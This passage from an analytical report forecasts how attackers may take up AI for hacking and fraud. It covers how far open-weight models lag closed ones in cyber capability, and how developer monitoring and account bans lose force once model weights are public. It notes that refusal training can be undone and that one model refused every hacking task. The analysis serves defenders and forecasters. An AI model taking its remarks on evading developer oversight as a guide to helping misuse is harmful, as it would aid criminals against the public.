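Attackers were slow to adopt several earlier tools because they had to learn to use them. Chatbots are much easier to learn because people can ask for what they want in ordinary language. In the numerical example, the new tool was worth 0.5 at first, compared with 4 for the old method. If it had required no learning, it would have been worth 3.5. That is still too little for the typical group to switch, but enough for about 24 percent of groups instead of almost none. A tool that is easy to learn can therefore attract early users before it is reliable enough for everyone.

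AI also improves faster than most earlier tools. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold each year. A criminal who tried AI in January and gave up might succeed with the same method in December. Forecasters should therefore repeat the comparison with the existing alternative every few months, and give more weight to recent failed attempts than to old ones.

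Tracking who acquires a technology gave useful signs of misuse for drones and printed guns, but it is much less informative for AI. One AI model can serve many purposes, so a person may already have it, and know how to use it, before thinking of a crime. An analyst who saw a terrorist group buying dozens of quadcopters had some warning, but a chatbot subscription reveals almost nothing about its owner's plans.

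AI agents may differ most from past technologies by supplying skills their users lack. Denning argued that terrorists lacked the skills for destructive hacking, but that argument is weaker if an agent can do a hacker's work. Criminals may not need to set up the agent themselves, since one expert in the 2026 survey describes other criminals selling AI-based attack tools as a service.

An AI agent can write malicious code, but it can't by itself give a terrorist explosives or laboratory practice, and a fraudster still needs somewhere to send the money. The older pattern is therefore most likely to break for crimes committed entirely on computers, and likely to last longer where what's missing is physical or where guns and bombs already serve the purpose.

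### The open-weight lag

How soon attackers can use the best AI without supervision depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an estimate from October 2026 that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. (People can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls.)

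AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open-weight models released earlier in 2026 four to seven months behind the frontier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from narrow tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.

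The lag also depends on the test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known security flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into working exploits. Epoch AI's and AISI's figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew between the summer and October.

If a lag of six to seven months continues, open-weight models should match the closed models of December 2026 by about June or July 2027. This capability forecast gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare, but it could easily be wrong. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

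Forecasters can infer much less about uptake from the lag between open-weight and closed models. The attackers in several of the largest known campaigns used commercial services rather than waiting for open-weight models. An open-weight model can also be good enough for a particular crime while it is still behind closed ones. For example, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *how far behind are open models* similarly says that an older model can be good enough for an experienced programmer.

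There are also early signs of use. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers had found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Agent software can be open-source while the model behind it is closed, so the use of these agents alone doesn't show that the attackers had escaped a developer's supervision.

### Watching accounts and banning users

The developer of a closed model can monitor and block requests and ban users, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts in its study. These measures make AI less valuable to criminals. If they halved the success rate in the fraud example, the 16 successes would fall to 8. But a ban often comes after some harm, and a banned user may be able to open another account.

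AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, developers can't reliably monitor or ban users, and can't take the model back. People can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and some models hardly refuse at all. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

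A move to open-weight models could also make misuse harder to see. Suppose half of the successful frauds come to light, mostly because AI companies notice suspicious accounts. If the groups moved to models on their own computers, that share might fall to a tenth. The average number of reports would then fall from 2 to 1.6, even though successful frauds rose from 4 to 16.
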